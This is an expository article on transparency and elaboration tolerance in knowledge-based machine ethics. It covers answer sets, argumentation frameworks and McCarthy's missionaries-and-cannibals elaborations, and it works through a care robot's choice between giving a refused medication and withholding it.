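# Transparency and Elaboration Tolerance in Knowledge-Based Systems for Ethical Decisions

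## How ethical decisions are written as rules and arguments

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build programs that can tell which of several actions is ethically best. Some programs learn their judgements from examples and store them as numerical weights, usually in a neural network. Others are knowledge-based systems, in which people write the relevant facts, duties, exceptions and values in a formal language. These form the knowledge base, and a separate general-purpose program draws conclusions from it. Researchers have put a good deal of moral philosophy into this form. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) surveys attempts to formalise Kant's categorical imperative, the doctrine of double effect and the duties of medical ethics, along with EthEl, a system that mainly reminds elderly patients to take their medicine.

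Advocates claim that knowledge-based systems have two properties, transparency and elaboration tolerance. Transparency is the ability to show users and designers the reasons for a decision. Elaboration tolerance is the ability to take in a new duty, exception or value with a small addition instead of a rewrite. A designer would want transparency because the people who live with such a machine will ask for its reasons, and elaboration tolerance because nobody can list every duty and exception in advance.

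*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a care robot that must give a patient medication that would very likely help her. The patient refuses it, and the robot has to choose between trying to persuade her and respecting her decision. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a similar case, in which an eldercare robot can warn a patient who refuses her medicine that it will notify a human overseer, and can then notify one.

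### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A fact is a statement that the system takes as given. A rule has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which lists the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Logic programmers write it with an arrow pointing from body to head. The simplest knowledge base for the robot has one fact and one rule:

```
due.
give ← due.
```

An inference engine is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. Given the fact that a medication is due and the rule that the robot gives medication when it is due, the engine derives `give`. The engine itself contains no medical knowledge. *Answer Set Programming*, a primer by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner that grew out of a 2009 summer school, explains this separation with the computer scientist Robert Kowalski's slogan "algorithm = logic + control". The logic is the knowledge specific to the problem,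 and the control is the procedure that processes it. In the primer's opening example, Sudoku, the programmer states that every row, column and block holds each digit exactly once, and the engine searches for a solution without the programmer having to specify how.

Some languages separate what a rule means from how it is executed better than others. In Prolog, the classic logic programming language, swapping two conditions in the body of a rule can make a query run forever, even though the rule's logical meaning is unchanged. In answer set programming, the later approach behind many of the ethical systems, the order of rules and conditions makes no difference. Someone adding a rule later can therefore put it anywhere in the file without changing what follows from it.

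### Default rules and negation as failure

The two-line knowledge base has an obvious fault. The robot gives the medication whatever the patient thinks about it. A default rule, one that applies unless there is information that it does not, repairs this:

```
give ← due, not refuses.
```

The word `not` stands for negation as failure, which makes `not refuses` true exactly when the system cannot derive `refuses`. When the only fact in the knowledge base is `due`, the system cannot derive `refuses`, so it concludes `give`. If `refuses` is then added as a fact, the system no longer concludes `give`. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that the system can withdraw an earlier conclusion when it receives new information.

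In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added, and contradictory premises imply everything. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) uses the stock example of birds, which typically fly, and penguins, which are birds that do not. People who know only that Joe is a bird conclude that he flies. When they learn that he is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion without feeling that they have contradicted themselves.

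Negation as failure treats a statement as false when the system cannot derive it. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) notes that logicians also call this the closed-world assumption. For a care robot, using it is a moral choice as much as a technical one. If a patient is asleep, or refuses but the microphone misses the words, the knowledge base contains no refusal, and the rule above gives the patient the tablet in both cases. Answer set programming also offers a stronger negation for what the system can show to be false. A cautious designer could write `give ← due, ¬refuses`, which applies only when the system can derive that the patient does not refuse.

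### Answer sets

It is easy to see what follows from a single default, but much harder when several defaults depend on one another. To settle this, Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a test for any guessed set of conclusions S in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988). The test deletes every rule whose body contains `not c` for some c in S, because S contradicts that condition. It then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules, because S satisfies them. The resulting rules contain no negation, so applying them until nothing new appears gives one definite set of conclusions. If that set is exactly S, then S is an answer set, also known as a stable model. *Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) still uses this definition.

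Two lines are enough to show what the test can do:

```
give ← not withhold.
withhold ← not give.
```

The program consisting of the rules `give ← not withhold` and `withhold ← not give` has exactly two answer sets, {give} and {withhold}. Testing {give} deletes the second rule, because its body contains `not give`, and removes `not withhold` from the first, which leaves the fact `give`. The only conclusion is therefore `give`, which matches the set being tested, so {give} is an answer set. By symmetry, {withhold} is another. The empty set fails because both rules become facts, giving two conclusions that are not in the set. The set {give, withhold} fails because both rules are deleted, leaving nothing to support either conclusion. A program may also have no answer sets, as with the single rule `p ← not p`. If p is absent from the set, the rule produces it, and if p is present, the rule that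 would support it is deleted.

Gelfond and Lifschitz thought of a stable model as a set of beliefs that a rational agent might hold, given the program as premises. Their semantics applied only to programs with exactly one stable model, and they doubted that anyone could reasonably choose between two symmetrical ones. Answer set programming later put multiple models to use. As Dyoub and colleagues describe it, the program states a problem and its answer sets are the possible solutions, which a program called a solver lists. This is convenient for ethics because a dilemma has more than one defensible solution and the rules do not determine which to choose.

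### Why ethical rules are usually defaults

According to Dyoub and colleagues, ethical rules are commonly understood as default rules, which means they allow exceptions. The philosophical model is W. D. Ross's 1930 list of "prima facie" duties, such as gratitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, an act of one of these kinds is always obligatory in some sense, but a conflicting duty may be more important in the circumstances. In the same account, Ross saw little use in trying to formulate exceptionless principles about what one ought to do all things considered. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen defends "hedged" principles, arguing that they can admit exceptions and still explain why acts are right or wrong and guide the people who hold them.

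Not all philosophers accept that moral rules are defaults with exceptions. Some think that morality rests on particular cases rather than on general principles, even principles that allow exceptions. Others, including Kant on lying, hold that certain rules have no exceptions. A programmer can easily encode a rule of this second kind by leaving out the `not` that introduces exceptions. The first position is harder to implement, because a designer must write something down. There is also a practical case for defaults, whichever position is right. Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021) implemented ethical reasoning in defeasible logic, another nonmonotonic formalism, and tried it on two case studies in which changing information altered the verdict. They found its separation of rules from exceptions particularly valuable, but thought its handling of plans and sequences of actions needed more work.

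Still, a default rule does not fully capture Ross's view that a duty stays in force even when another duty outweighs it. A person who breaks a promise for good reason has still broken a promise. Once the patient refuses, the rule `give ← due, not refuses` stops applying, and the answer set {due, refuses} does not show that withholding the drug leaves a duty unmet. A representation that keeps both duties needs some way to record that they conflict.

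### Arguments and attacks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied one. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. The content of the arguments plays no part at this level. Dung's first example is a quarrel between representatives of two warring countries over who is blocking negotiations, and its three arguments stand in the same relations as these three about the robot:

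- G: give the medication, because without it the patient may come to serious harm.
- R: withhold it, because the patient refuses it.
- C: the refusal does not count, because the patient mistook the drug for another one.

G and R attack each other, C attacks R, and nothing attacks C:

```
G ⇄ R ← C
```

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. {G, C} and {R} are conflict-free, but {G, R} is not. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument, and it is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {R} is not admissible, because C attacks R and R does not attack C. {G} is admissible, because only R attacks G and G attacks R. The empty set is always admissible, because it has no members.

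An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together under some stated criterion, and three criteria matter most. To build the grounded extension, the cautious one of the three, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, here only C, and adds every argument that this set defends. C attacks R, G's only attacker, so G is added. This step repeats until it adds nothing new. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. On this graph all three criteria yield {G, C}, so the robot gives the medication.

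The grounded, preferred and stable extensions differ when C is missing. G and R then attack each other, so every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. {G} and {R} are both preferred and stable extensions. The textbook example of this graph is the Nixon diamond, in which Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A reasoner who follows the grounded extension draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while one who follows the preferred or stable extensions can adopt either view but not both.

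Preferred and stable extensions can differ when arguments undermine themselves. In Toni's example, a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks itself. Both {a} and {b} are preferred, but only {b} is stable, because {a} neither contains c nor attacks it. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable one. The smallest such framework is a single argument that attacks itself. If a system with a large knowledge base requires a stable extension, one paradoxical rule can block conclusions that have nothing to do with it. Dung took this as a reason to favour preferred extensions, and noted the reply that such a knowledge base has a bug that someone should fix.

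Rules and arguments turn out to be two views of one thing. Dung proved that every logic program yields an argumentation framework whose stable extensions match the program's answer sets. The program with `give` and `withhold` becomes two arguments in mutual attack, and `p ← not p` becomes an argument that attacks itself. The translation also runs the other way, and takes two lines:

```
acc(X) ← not defeat(X).
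defeat(X) ← attack(Y, X), acc(Y).
```

In an answer set program, an argument is acceptable unless the program can derive that it is defeated, and it is defeated if an acceptable argument attacks it. Once an engineer adds the attacks as facts, the program's answer sets give the stable extensions. The engineer can therefore write a conflict as arguments and use an answer set solver to compute the extensions.

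### The dilemma in assumption-based form

Dung's framework takes arguments as given, whereas assumption-based argumentation constructs them. Toni defines an assumption-based framework as a language with rules, assumptions and contraries. The rules have heads and bodies, as before. Assumptions are statements that a reasoner may adopt without proof and that an opponent may challenge. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement whose derivation counts against it. An argument is a derivation of a claim from a set of assumptions using the rules. One argument attacks another when its claim is the contrary of an assumption on which the other rests.

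An argument can be attacked only through its assumptions, so one that relies solely on facts and rules cannot be attacked. The scheme also covers negation as failure if `not refuses` is treated as an assumption whose contrary is `refuses`.

Baldi and colleagues write the medication dilemma with two assumptions, `respect_autonomy` and `act_beneficently`. The contrary of the first is `ca` and the contrary of the second is `cb`. There are six rules, here in slightly shorter notation:

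```
refuses ←
high_risk ←
give ← high_risk, act_beneficently
withhold ← refuses, respect_autonomy
ca ← give, refuses
cb ← withhold, high_risk
```

The first two lines are facts about the patient. The second summarizes a separate component's assessment, which uses scores such as 9 out of 10 for the severity of her physical condition and 8 out of 10 for her mental risk. The next two lines connect each principle with the action it calls for. The last two state that giving medicine to someone who refuses it violates autonomy, and that withholding it from someone at high risk violates beneficence.

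If the robot assumes `act_beneficently`, combining that with `high_risk` yields `give`. Combining `give` with `refuses` yields `ca`, the contrary of `respect_autonomy`, so the first assumption attacks the second. If the robot instead assumes `respect_autonomy`, combining that with `refuses` yields `withhold`. Combining `withhold` with `high_risk` yields `cb`, the contrary of `act_beneficently`, so the second assumption also attacks the first. This is the same tie as between G and R, but the attacks now follow from the rules instead of being drawn by hand.

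Checking each set of assumptions identifies the stable extensions. The set containing both assumptions is not stable, because they attack each other. The empty set is not stable either, because it leaves out both assumptions and attacks neither. {act_beneficently} is stable because it attacks the one assumption it leaves out, and under it the robot gives the medication. {respect_autonomy} is stable for the same reason, and under it the robot withholds the medication. Baldi and colleagues run this search on an answer set solver called clingo. Their program generates candidate sets with the two-line pattern from earlier, in which an assumption is in unless it is out, and out unless it is in.

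Deleting the first line removes the patient's refusal. The system can then derive neither `withhold` nor either contrary, and no attacks remain. The only stable extension contains both principles, so the robot gives the medication. Baldi and colleagues work out these two cases, and the same rules settle the other two combinations of facts.

| Patient refuses | Risk is high | Stable extensions | Action |
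|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | {act_beneficently} and {respect_autonomy} | give in the first, withhold in the second |
| no | yes | {act_beneficently, respect_autonomy} | give |
| yes | no | {act_beneficently, respect_autonomy} | withhold |
| no | no | {act_beneficently, respect_autonomy} | none follows |

The dilemma exists only in the first row, where both facts hold. The last row shows a gap in the rules that anyone who can read the six lines can find. A willing patient at low risk gets nothing, because no rule gives the robot a reason to act.

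In the first row, the system returns two answers and does not choose between them, because Baldi and colleagues want it to untangle the conflict for a person, who then decides. A weighted version of their framework adds numbers to help with the decision. Even without the numbers, the result contains more than the plain default rule could supply, because the extension that respects the patient's autonomy also yields `cb`. A system that withholds the drug therefore records that doing so harms her health.

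## What elaboration tolerance means

The six rules of the medication dilemma cover one patient, two principles and two facts about her. A robot in daily use would soon meet something they leave out, such as a daughter who refuses on her mother's behalf, and its designers would have to change the rules. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, John McCarthy (2003), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gives that name to the property that makes such changes easy. A formalism is elaboration tolerant to the extent that it is "convenient" to change the facts written in it when something new comes up or circumstances change. McCarthy says he first mentioned the idea in a 1988 article. He presented the paper at a workshop in January 1998 and was still revising it in 2003.

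An elaboration is a change to a set of represented facts to take account of something new. McCarthy calls the simplest kind, which adds sentences without editing any, an additive elaboration. People make additive elaborations whenever they talk. Adding "The boat leaks" to a story about a river changes the story, but the earlier sentences need no revision because listeners already know what leaks do to boats. McCarthy wanted a logical language that would handle elaborations as well as English does when combined with that background knowledge, and he admitted that his paper did not achieve this.

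In a 1988 draft, *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, McCarthy had explained why artificial intelligence needs such a language. Science textbooks advise modellers to decide first which phenomena a model will cover, as a statistician does by choosing a sample space and a logician by choosing a vocabulary. McCarthy thought this advice useless for a program that has to cope with ordinary life, where nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. His example is a program that books flights from timetables and prices. An experienced travel agent who reads that a summit is about to open in Moscow might route a client through another city, but the program has no way to take the news into account. The designer of a care robot faces much the same problem.

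### A river crossing in three numbers

McCarthy's test case is an old puzzle, which he compares to the fruit flies that geneticists breed. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river with one boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat them. How can all six cross?

Most textbooks use an encoding by the computer scientist Saul Amarel. It describes a state by three numbers (m, c, b): the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at (3,3,1) and ends at (0,0,0). A move (i, j) puts i missionaries and j cannibals in the boat:

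```
moves (i, j):    (1,0)  (2,0)  (0,1)  (0,2)  (1,1)
boat leaves:     (m, c, 1) → (m − i, c − j, 0)
boat returns:    (m, c, 0) → (m + i, c + j, 1)
safe(m, c):      m = 0 or m ≥ c
allowed state:   safe(m, c) and safe(3 − m, 3 − c)
```

There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and the safety test rejects twelve of them. Searching the rest is a beginner's exercise. Without the commas, one solution runs:

```
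331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
```

Two cannibals row over, one brings the boat back, two more row over, and so on for eleven crossings.

McCarthy objects that the person who wrote the encoding has already done most of the thinking. The expression 3 − m, for instance, relies on the fact that a missionary who is not on one bank must be on the other, and McCarthy counts working that out as part of solving the puzzle. The resulting encoding contains nothing about rivers, boats or people, so it has no terms for stating a new fact about them.

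### Four changes to the puzzle

McCarthy compares this encoding with the situation calculus, a family of logical notations in which situations are objects and each action leads from one situation to another. In his version, a crossing moves a group to the other bank unless something about the crossing is abnormal, and the reasoner assumes no more abnormality than the facts require. A separate sentence limits the boat to two:

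```
crossable(group) → 0 < size(group) < 3
```

The two representations respond very differently to the same four elaborations.

| Elaboration | Three-number encoding | Situation calculus | Effect on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each | edit the numbers | edit the numbers | no solution |
| One oar on each bank | redesign the state | add sentences | still solvable |
| A bridge | edit the moves | add sentences | any number can cross |
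| A missionary who walks on water | redesign the state | edit the boat limit, or add a sentence that McCarthy calls a cheat | four of each can cross |

Neither representation can take the change from three to four as an addition, even though it looks like the smallest change of all. In ordinary logic, a sentence giving four missionaries contradicts the sentence giving three. People get round this by talking about the problem itself, as in "change the numbers to four". McCarthy's logic had no such device, so he had to replace certain occurrences of the number 3 by hand, which he calls "minor brain surgery". A teacher, by contrast, can tell a pupil something new without knowing how the pupil's brain stores what the pupil already knows. An editor has to find the right sentence and know its exact form. Here the editor also has to know which 3 to change, because the one in the boat limit has nothing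 to do with the number of missionaries.

If there is one oar on each bank, one person can row alone, but two people need both oars. The triple (m, c, b) cannot record where the oars are. In the situation calculus, McCarthy adds a sentence that makes a crossing abnormal if the group outnumbers the oars in the boat. He also adds facts about where the oars start and an action for picking one up. A cannibal can then row over with one oar and bring back the other, after which the old solution works. McCarthy found this sentence rather ad hoc. It requires one oar per passenger, so if the boat is later enlarged to hold three people, the third will need a third oar.

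The three-number encoding cannot accommodate a bridge, because every move in it takes the boat across, and a person who walks over leaves the boat behind. In the situation calculus, a bridge can be added with new sentences alone, and the boat can remain in the problem. If the bridge holds two people at once, any number can then cross in pairs of one missionary and one cannibal.

The missionary who can walk on water is Jesus, and the encoding has no way to single him out because it only counts missionaries. In the situation calculus McCarthy could "sneak in" Jesus by rewriting the boat limit so that it ignores him when it counts passengers. He rejects this as "education by brain surgery". He then offers an addition instead:

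```
crossable(group) → crossable(group ∪ {Jesus})
```

Under the added sentence, any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus. McCarthy suspects that this is a cheat because it contains nothing about walking on water. It also has a fault he does not mention. If two ordinary passengers can cross, the sentence implies that they can also cross with Jesus, but that makes three people, and the boat limit forbids three. It follows that no two ordinary passengers can ever cross together, so the sentence makes the crossing harder. It would have the intended effect only if the boat limit were a default.

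Adding `crossable(group) → 0 < size(group) < 4` to enlarge the boat fails for the same reason. The old limit still applies, and a group of three still breaks it. Even when a formalism takes in a change easily, its author may misjudge what the change does, as McCarthy did with this one. He wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not, and a note of September 2003 credits Joohyung Lee with showing that five can.

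### Why tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning

McCarthy holds that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning. The argument goes back to his 1980 paper on circumscription, a logical method for assuming that nothing exists, or goes wrong, beyond what the stated facts require. He imagines giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the dunce replies that it doesn't rule one out either. If the puzzler excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he sees the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars.

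To solve the puzzle, a reasoner has to conclude that the boat works and that there is no other way across. If someone then adds that there is a bridge a mile upstream and that the boat has a leak, the reasoner has to give up both conclusions. Classical logic does not allow this. A designer who uses only classical logic must either leave out the assumptions about bridges and leaks or write them in as facts. If the designer leaves them out, the program cannot solve the puzzle. If the designer writes them in, the new sentence contradicts them and someone has to edit them.

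Some of McCarthy's critics suggested using probabilities instead, treating a bridge as merely unlikely. He answered that people settle on the normal reading of the story before they consider sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. A reasoner would need to reach that normal reading first, and he thought this would require nonmonotonic reasoning.

Additive elaboration needs defaults, but defaults alone are not enough. McCarthy notes that the elaborations a formalism tolerates depend on which aspects of the matter it treats nonmonotonically. He made his own crossing rule a default, so he could add oars, but he left the boat limit strict, so he could not loosen it. Defaults also place a requirement on the language, which must be able to refer to "something wrong with the boat" in general before the reasoner can assume that nothing is wrong with it.

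By convention, a puzzle mentions everything relevant. McCarthy writes that if six real people arrived at a river with this problem, one would treat the absence of a bridge only as a hypothesis. Likewise, when a care robot assumes its patient has no allergy because no one has recorded one, that assumption is only a hypothesis, since the record may omit relevant facts.

### Kinds of elaboration

McCarthy orders elaborations roughly by how much they change the representation. The simplest is adding a sentence, followed by changing the value of a parameter. A larger change is giving a predicate another argument, so that "is a cannibal" becomes "is a cannibal in situation s". He then describes about fifteen kinds of elaboration, without claiming that the list is complete.

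Some elaborations should change nothing. If the missionaries and cannibals have hats they can exchange, the reasoning that led to the old plan should remain valid, and the program should find the plan as easily as before once someone tells it to ignore hats. Other elaborations, such as the oars, add a precondition, an action, an effect or an object.

Harder changes affect the vocabulary. Suppose three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal. Being a cannibal then depends on the situation instead of being fixed. If the designer has built missionaries and cannibals into the language as separate types, the language rules out conversion. McCarthy suspected that letting every property vary with the situation from the start would lead to an infinite regress, though he could not yet say how. Other changes generalise an action, for instance by naming both the bank of departure and the bank of arrival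 instead of just one. Still others split a category in two, for example by distinguishing strong cannibals from weak ones.

*Quantification and Aggregation over Concepts of the Ontology* (2022) describes a medical knowledge base with predicates such as `hasFever`, to which someone wants to add a rule about symptoms in general. A common technique is to turn each symptom into an object and write `Has(patient, fever)`, but this change of vocabulary means rewriting the existing knowledge base to add one rule. The paper instead extends the logic so that a rule can refer to the concept of having a fever, which leaves the existing sentences unchanged.

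Several of McCarthy's remaining kinds of elaboration concern time and agency. A designer may need to break the crossing down into rowing and bailing, or to let two actions happen at once because the boat leaks and someone must bail while another rows. Events may also occur that nobody chose. The designer may have to treat the people as agents, so that someone has to persuade a cannibal to row back. Sometimes a program has to compare situations, for example to tell whether a cannibal is hungrier than he was.

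### Same conclusions, different responses to change

Two descriptions can agree on everything that follows from them and still respond differently to the same elaboration. Tom Costello, who worked with McCarthy, suggested an example about the size of the boat:

```
A:  missionaries = 3        B:  missionaries = 3
    capacity = 2                capacity = missionaries − 1
```

Each description implies every sentence of the other, so they have the same logical consequences. If the number of missionaries and cannibals changes to four, the boat in A still holds two and nobody can complete the crossing, while the boat in B holds three and everyone can. McCarthy concludes that translating an English description into logic and keeping only the set of consequences can lose information that determines how the description should change.

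The same choice comes up whenever someone writes a number into an ethical rule. Suppose a patient's drug can be up to four hours late without harm, and the robot should alert a nurse halfway through that delay. A designer could write "after two hours" or "after half the safe delay". Both rules produce the same alerts until the doctor prescribes a drug with a safe delay of one hour. The first rule then alerts the nurse an hour after the safe delay has ended, while the second alerts her after thirty minutes. A reviewer who checks only the robot's decisions from before the new prescription cannot tell which rule it uses.

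With defaults, even a pure addition can expose such a difference. The programs `give.` and `give ← not refuses.` both have {give} as their only answer set. If a designer adds the fact `refuses` to each, only the second stops deriving `give`, the decision to give the drug. Logic programmers call two programs strongly equivalent if adding the same rules to both always leaves them with the same answer sets.

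### Belief revision, short code, modularity and robustness

The most closely related subject is belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, its central model, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes. According to an older version of the entry, the model's operations include expansion, which adds a sentence and removes nothing, and contraction, which leaves a smaller set that no longer contains a given sentence.

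McCarthy sees much in common between belief revision and elaboration tolerance but thinks they start from opposite ends. Belief revision starts with a sentence to add or remove and works out the effect, whereas a designer who wants elaboration tolerance starts with the effect and asks what to add or change, which may include new vocabulary. The boat example shows another difference. The AGM model works on belief sets that contain all their own logical consequences. Descriptions A and B have the same consequences, so they produce the same belief set, and nothing in it shows which one the designer wrote.

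A short encoding is not necessarily elaboration tolerant. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) defines the space efficiency, or succinctness, of a formalism as its ability to represent knowledge in little space. Amarel's encoding takes only a few lines, and McCarthy reports that Amarel preferred it because it gives the smallest set of states to search. It keeps that set small by leaving out almost everything that a later elaboration might mention. A designer may be able to use a compact representation alongside a fuller one. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* describes two well-known representations of the puzzle in an interactive theorem prover, where abstraction helps the user find solutions without starting again.

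Modularity, the division of a system into fairly self-contained parts, makes elaboration easier but does not guarantee it. In *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004) borrowed from object-oriented programming, in which classes of object inherit properties from more general classes and may override them. They modelled the original puzzle as if they knew nothing of McCarthy's variants, and deliberately fixed the boat's capacity at two. To enlarge the boat, they added a class with an adjustable capacity that overrides the old limit. They represented Jesus as a special kind of missionary group that can move between unconnected places. Hats were harder to add because the original model had only groups of a given size, so they had to add individual people and a rule matching each person's movements to the changes in group size.

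In this way they modelled all nineteen elaborations then on McCarthy's list without removing or changing any of the general domain description. But they treated the particular puzzle, with its numbers and starting positions, as an instance that the user writes afresh each time. Four missionaries and four cannibals therefore count as a new instance of the same domain, although someone still has to replace two 3s with 4s, which McCarthy calls surgery. The disagreement is over where the domain ends and the instance begins, and a designer who puts more into the instance will report more tolerance.

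A robot can be robust to bad input without being elaboration tolerant, and vice versa, but the two properties are easy to confuse because both concern the unexpected. A robust robot still behaves acceptably when its microphone garbles a patient's "no". Elaboration tolerance matters when the input is correct but the knowledge base has no rule for it, as when the daughter refuses on her mother's behalf.

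### How convenient is "convenient"?

McCarthy's definition relies on the word "convenient", but how convenient a change is depends on who is making it. The person who wrote a rule may edit it in seconds, while a nurse who knows that it is wrong may never find it in the file. In *Beyond Minimizing Change*, Costello (1997) avoided the word by defining the elaboration tolerance of a nonmonotonic approach as the changes to its conclusions that one can make by conjoining new information, that is, by adding sentences. With this definition, one can compare approaches by the kinds of change each allows.

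Costello applied this test to methods of reasoning about action. Most of them are meant to capture the frame assumption, that things tend to stay as they are. He found that almost all of them let a designer add effects and drop preconditions. He also showed that a different default, that an action has as few preconditions as possible, lets a designer add both effects and preconditions, but this default conflicts with the frame assumption.

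Suppose a program has a rule that a painkiller works after a meal, and by default pain persists. A designer can remove the meal precondition by adding one sentence stating that the drug also works on an empty stomach. If the default is instead that the drug works, the designer can add a precondition with a sentence stating that it fails after vomiting. Which changes are easy to make depends on the program's defaults, so no single score for tolerance will suit every purpose.

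This definition covers only additions. *Combining Narratives*, a 1998 paper by Costello and McCarthy, starts with the broader idea that a theory is tolerant if it can take in new information with "only simple changes", but then considers only added sentences. By that standard, replacing a 3 with a 4 is as much a failure as redesigning the whole state, while adding a hundred lines of rules is a success. A designer who avoids edits also still has to know the existing text. To add the oars, McCarthy had to name the abnormality that his crossing rule checks for, and he could do that only because he knew how he had written the rule.

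*Toward a Formalization of Elaboration Tolerance: Adding and Deleting Axioms* (Amir, 2001) includes deletion as well as addition. Once deletion is allowed, changing the number to four of each is a modest edit that deletes the old number and adds the new one. But almost any edit can be described as a deletion followed by an addition, even replacing the entire knowledge base, so the two operations do not by themselves separate a small change from a large one. Counting the affected sentences would help, but it would leave out the work of finding them, which can take a day even when only one sentence is affected.

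Asking how a system handles a particular kind of change is therefore more useful to a designer than asking whether the system is elaboration tolerant in general. Can someone make the change just by adding sentences? If not, how many sentences must they edit, and how much must they know about the existing ones?

### Elaborations of an ethical knowledge base

McCarthy's kinds of elaboration carry over to the care robot, even with the smallest useful knowledge base from earlier:

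```
due.
give ← due, not refuses.
```

| Ethical change | Kind of elaboration | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The patient changes her religion, which has no bearing on the drug | irrelevant fact | add the fact; the decision stays the same |
| The robot must also report missed doses | new duty with a new action | add `report ← missed` |
| An allergy now rules out the drug | new exception | edit the rule, unless it already has room for further exceptions |
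| A second patient moves in | new affected party | rewrite the predicates so that they name a patient |
| A refusal lapses after a day | property that depends on the situation | give `refuses` a time and rewrite the rules that use it |
| Only an informed refusal counts | splitting an entity | separate two kinds of refusal and check which one each rule means |
| Serious risk counts for more than slight risk | duty that becomes a matter of degree | replace true-or-false conditions with amounts |

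The new duty to report missed doses is easy to add because no existing rule mentions reporting them. A duty that conflicts with an existing one is harder to add. Suppose the patient must take nothing by mouth before an operation, and the designer adds `withhold ← operation`. When the dose is due and the operation is near, the program derives both `give` and `withhold`, because nothing in it makes the two incompatible. In the assumption-based version of the dilemma, the designer can add both the duty and the conflict by writing the new principle as an assumption with its own contrary and then adding rules for how each action violates it.

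A designer can handle the new exception without editing any existing rule by adding `refuses ← allergic`. The robot then correctly withholds the drug from a patient with an allergy, but the knowledge base falsely records that she refused it. Any other rule that depends on refusal, such as one that sends someone to persuade her, will also apply to her. This shortcut gets the right result without stating the real reason, like letting Jesus cross without mentioning that he can walk on water. A cleaner method is to write each default with a general condition for exceptions, so that later rules can add exceptions without changing it.

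A second patient shows how much depends on the original vocabulary. The fact `refuses` does not record who refuses, so with two people in the house it could stop the robot from giving medicine to the wrong one. The designer has to rewrite the rule:

```
give(P) ← due(P), not refuses(P).
```

Here P stands for any patient. Once the rules have been revised this way, adding a third or fourth patient requires only new facts. But a visitor who might swallow a tablet left on the table requires rules written from scratch, because the robot owes her protection rather than treatment.

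Making a duty a matter of degree can require rewriting existing rules as well as adding new ones. Suppose the six-rule version receives a risk score from 0 to 10 instead of the plain fact `high_risk`. The designer can add a bridging rule, such as `high_risk ← risk(N), N ≥ 7`, and leave the other rules alone, but the robot will then treat a score of 7 exactly like a score of 10. If a grave risk should outweigh a mild objection but a moderate risk should not, the robot has to compare the level of risk with the strength of the refusal, and `refuses` has no strength attached. The designer must add one and rewrite the rules that treat the patient's refusal and her risk as simply true or false.

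## Adding exceptions without editing the original rule

The rule `give ← due, not refuses` has room for one exception. When an allergy calls for another, the designer must either edit the rule or pretend that the patient refused. Logic programmers avoid this by giving the rule a name, here r1, and a single general condition:

```
give ← due, not ab(r1).
```

The predicate `ab` is short for "abnormal", and `ab(r1)` means that something about the current case stops rule r1 from applying. McCarthy's crossing rule had a condition of this kind. The designer lists what might be abnormal in later lines, not in the rule itself, and each of those lines can have its own name and exceptions.

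### Four lines, four verdicts

Consider a patient whose dose is due and who refuses it. She has dementia and can no longer understand the decision, so in medical terms she lacks capacity. Years ago, while she still had capacity, she signed an advance refusal of this drug. The knowledge base contains all four facts from the start, and the designer adds the rules one at a time:

```
r1:   give ← due, not ab(r1).
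r2:   ab(r1) ← refuses, not ab(r2).
r3:   ab(r2) ← lacks_capacity, not ab(r3).
r4:   ab(r3) ← advance_refusal.
```

With r1 alone, the system cannot derive `ab(r1)`, so it concludes `give`. Adding r2 makes refusal an exception, so the system derives `ab(r1)` and no longer concludes `give`. Adding r3 makes incapacity an exception to that exception. The system derives `ab(r2)`, which blocks r2, so it concludes `give` again. Adding r4 blocks r3, so her refusal counts again and the system no longer concludes `give`.

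A programmer could write the same policy as one if-then statement:

| Latest rule | Does `give` follow? | The same policy as an if-then condition |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | yes | `if due` |
| r2 | no | `if due and not refuses` |
| r3 | yes | `if due and (not refuses or lacks_capacity)` |
| r4 | no | `if due and (not refuses or (lacks_capacity and not advance_refusal))` |

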